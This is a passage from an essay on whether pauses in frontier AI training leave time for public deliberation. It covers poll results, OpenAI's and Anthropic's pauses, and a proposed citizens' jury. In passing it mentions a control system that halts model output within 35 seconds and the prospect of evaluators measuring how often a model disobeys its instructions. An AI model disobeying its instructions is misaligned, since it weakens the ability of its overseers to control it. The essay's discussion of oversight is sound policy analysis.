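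These poll results give legislators good reason to consider a slowdown, and they make it hard to dismiss the proposal as the worry of a few insiders. Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said that Amodei's warning had persuaded him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. But legislators can't learn from polls which method to use or what to do if China refuses to slow down. Nor do the polls give any company a mandate to set the pace for everyone. Trump can also answer them by pointing out that voters elected him.

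A citizens' assembly could consider the questions that polls leave out. Its members could hear that a wait of 60 to 90 days might delay full automation of AI research by two months, learn what patients might lose in that time, and say whether the trade-off seemed fair.

### What people did with the extra time

So far, companies have used their pauses for technical work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety when it paused some training in August. After the September pause, the company resumed frontier training without live internet access. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic said its six-week pause was primarily for protecting the new model from theft and improving its alignment (how well its behaviour matches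 what people intend). In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

This work may help a later public discussion. If evaluators find out how often a model disobeys its instructions, a jury will have better evidence. But neither company made its return to training depend on any public discussion, and better containment doesn't determine how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it.

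House Democrats arranged a meeting on AI in September, and Johnson wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major companies to meet as soon as possible. Those are negotiations among people who already have power, whereas the global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would involve everyone else. Nobody has linked a pause to that assembly.

Pacing can therefore give time for public deliberation, as Amodei claims, but only if the pause is long enough, somebody organises the discussion, and the public learns of the pause before it is half over. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, and the public learned of it on about the sixth day. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, after it had begun.

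Improving safeguards and holding a citizens' jury during the same delay would interfere little with each other, because the jury would need the engineers working on safeguards only as occasional witnesses. Citizens' juries last five weeks on average. If Anthropic had announced its six-week delay a few months ahead, and a public body had recruited jurors by the time the delay started, a jury of average length could have reported before training began in January.
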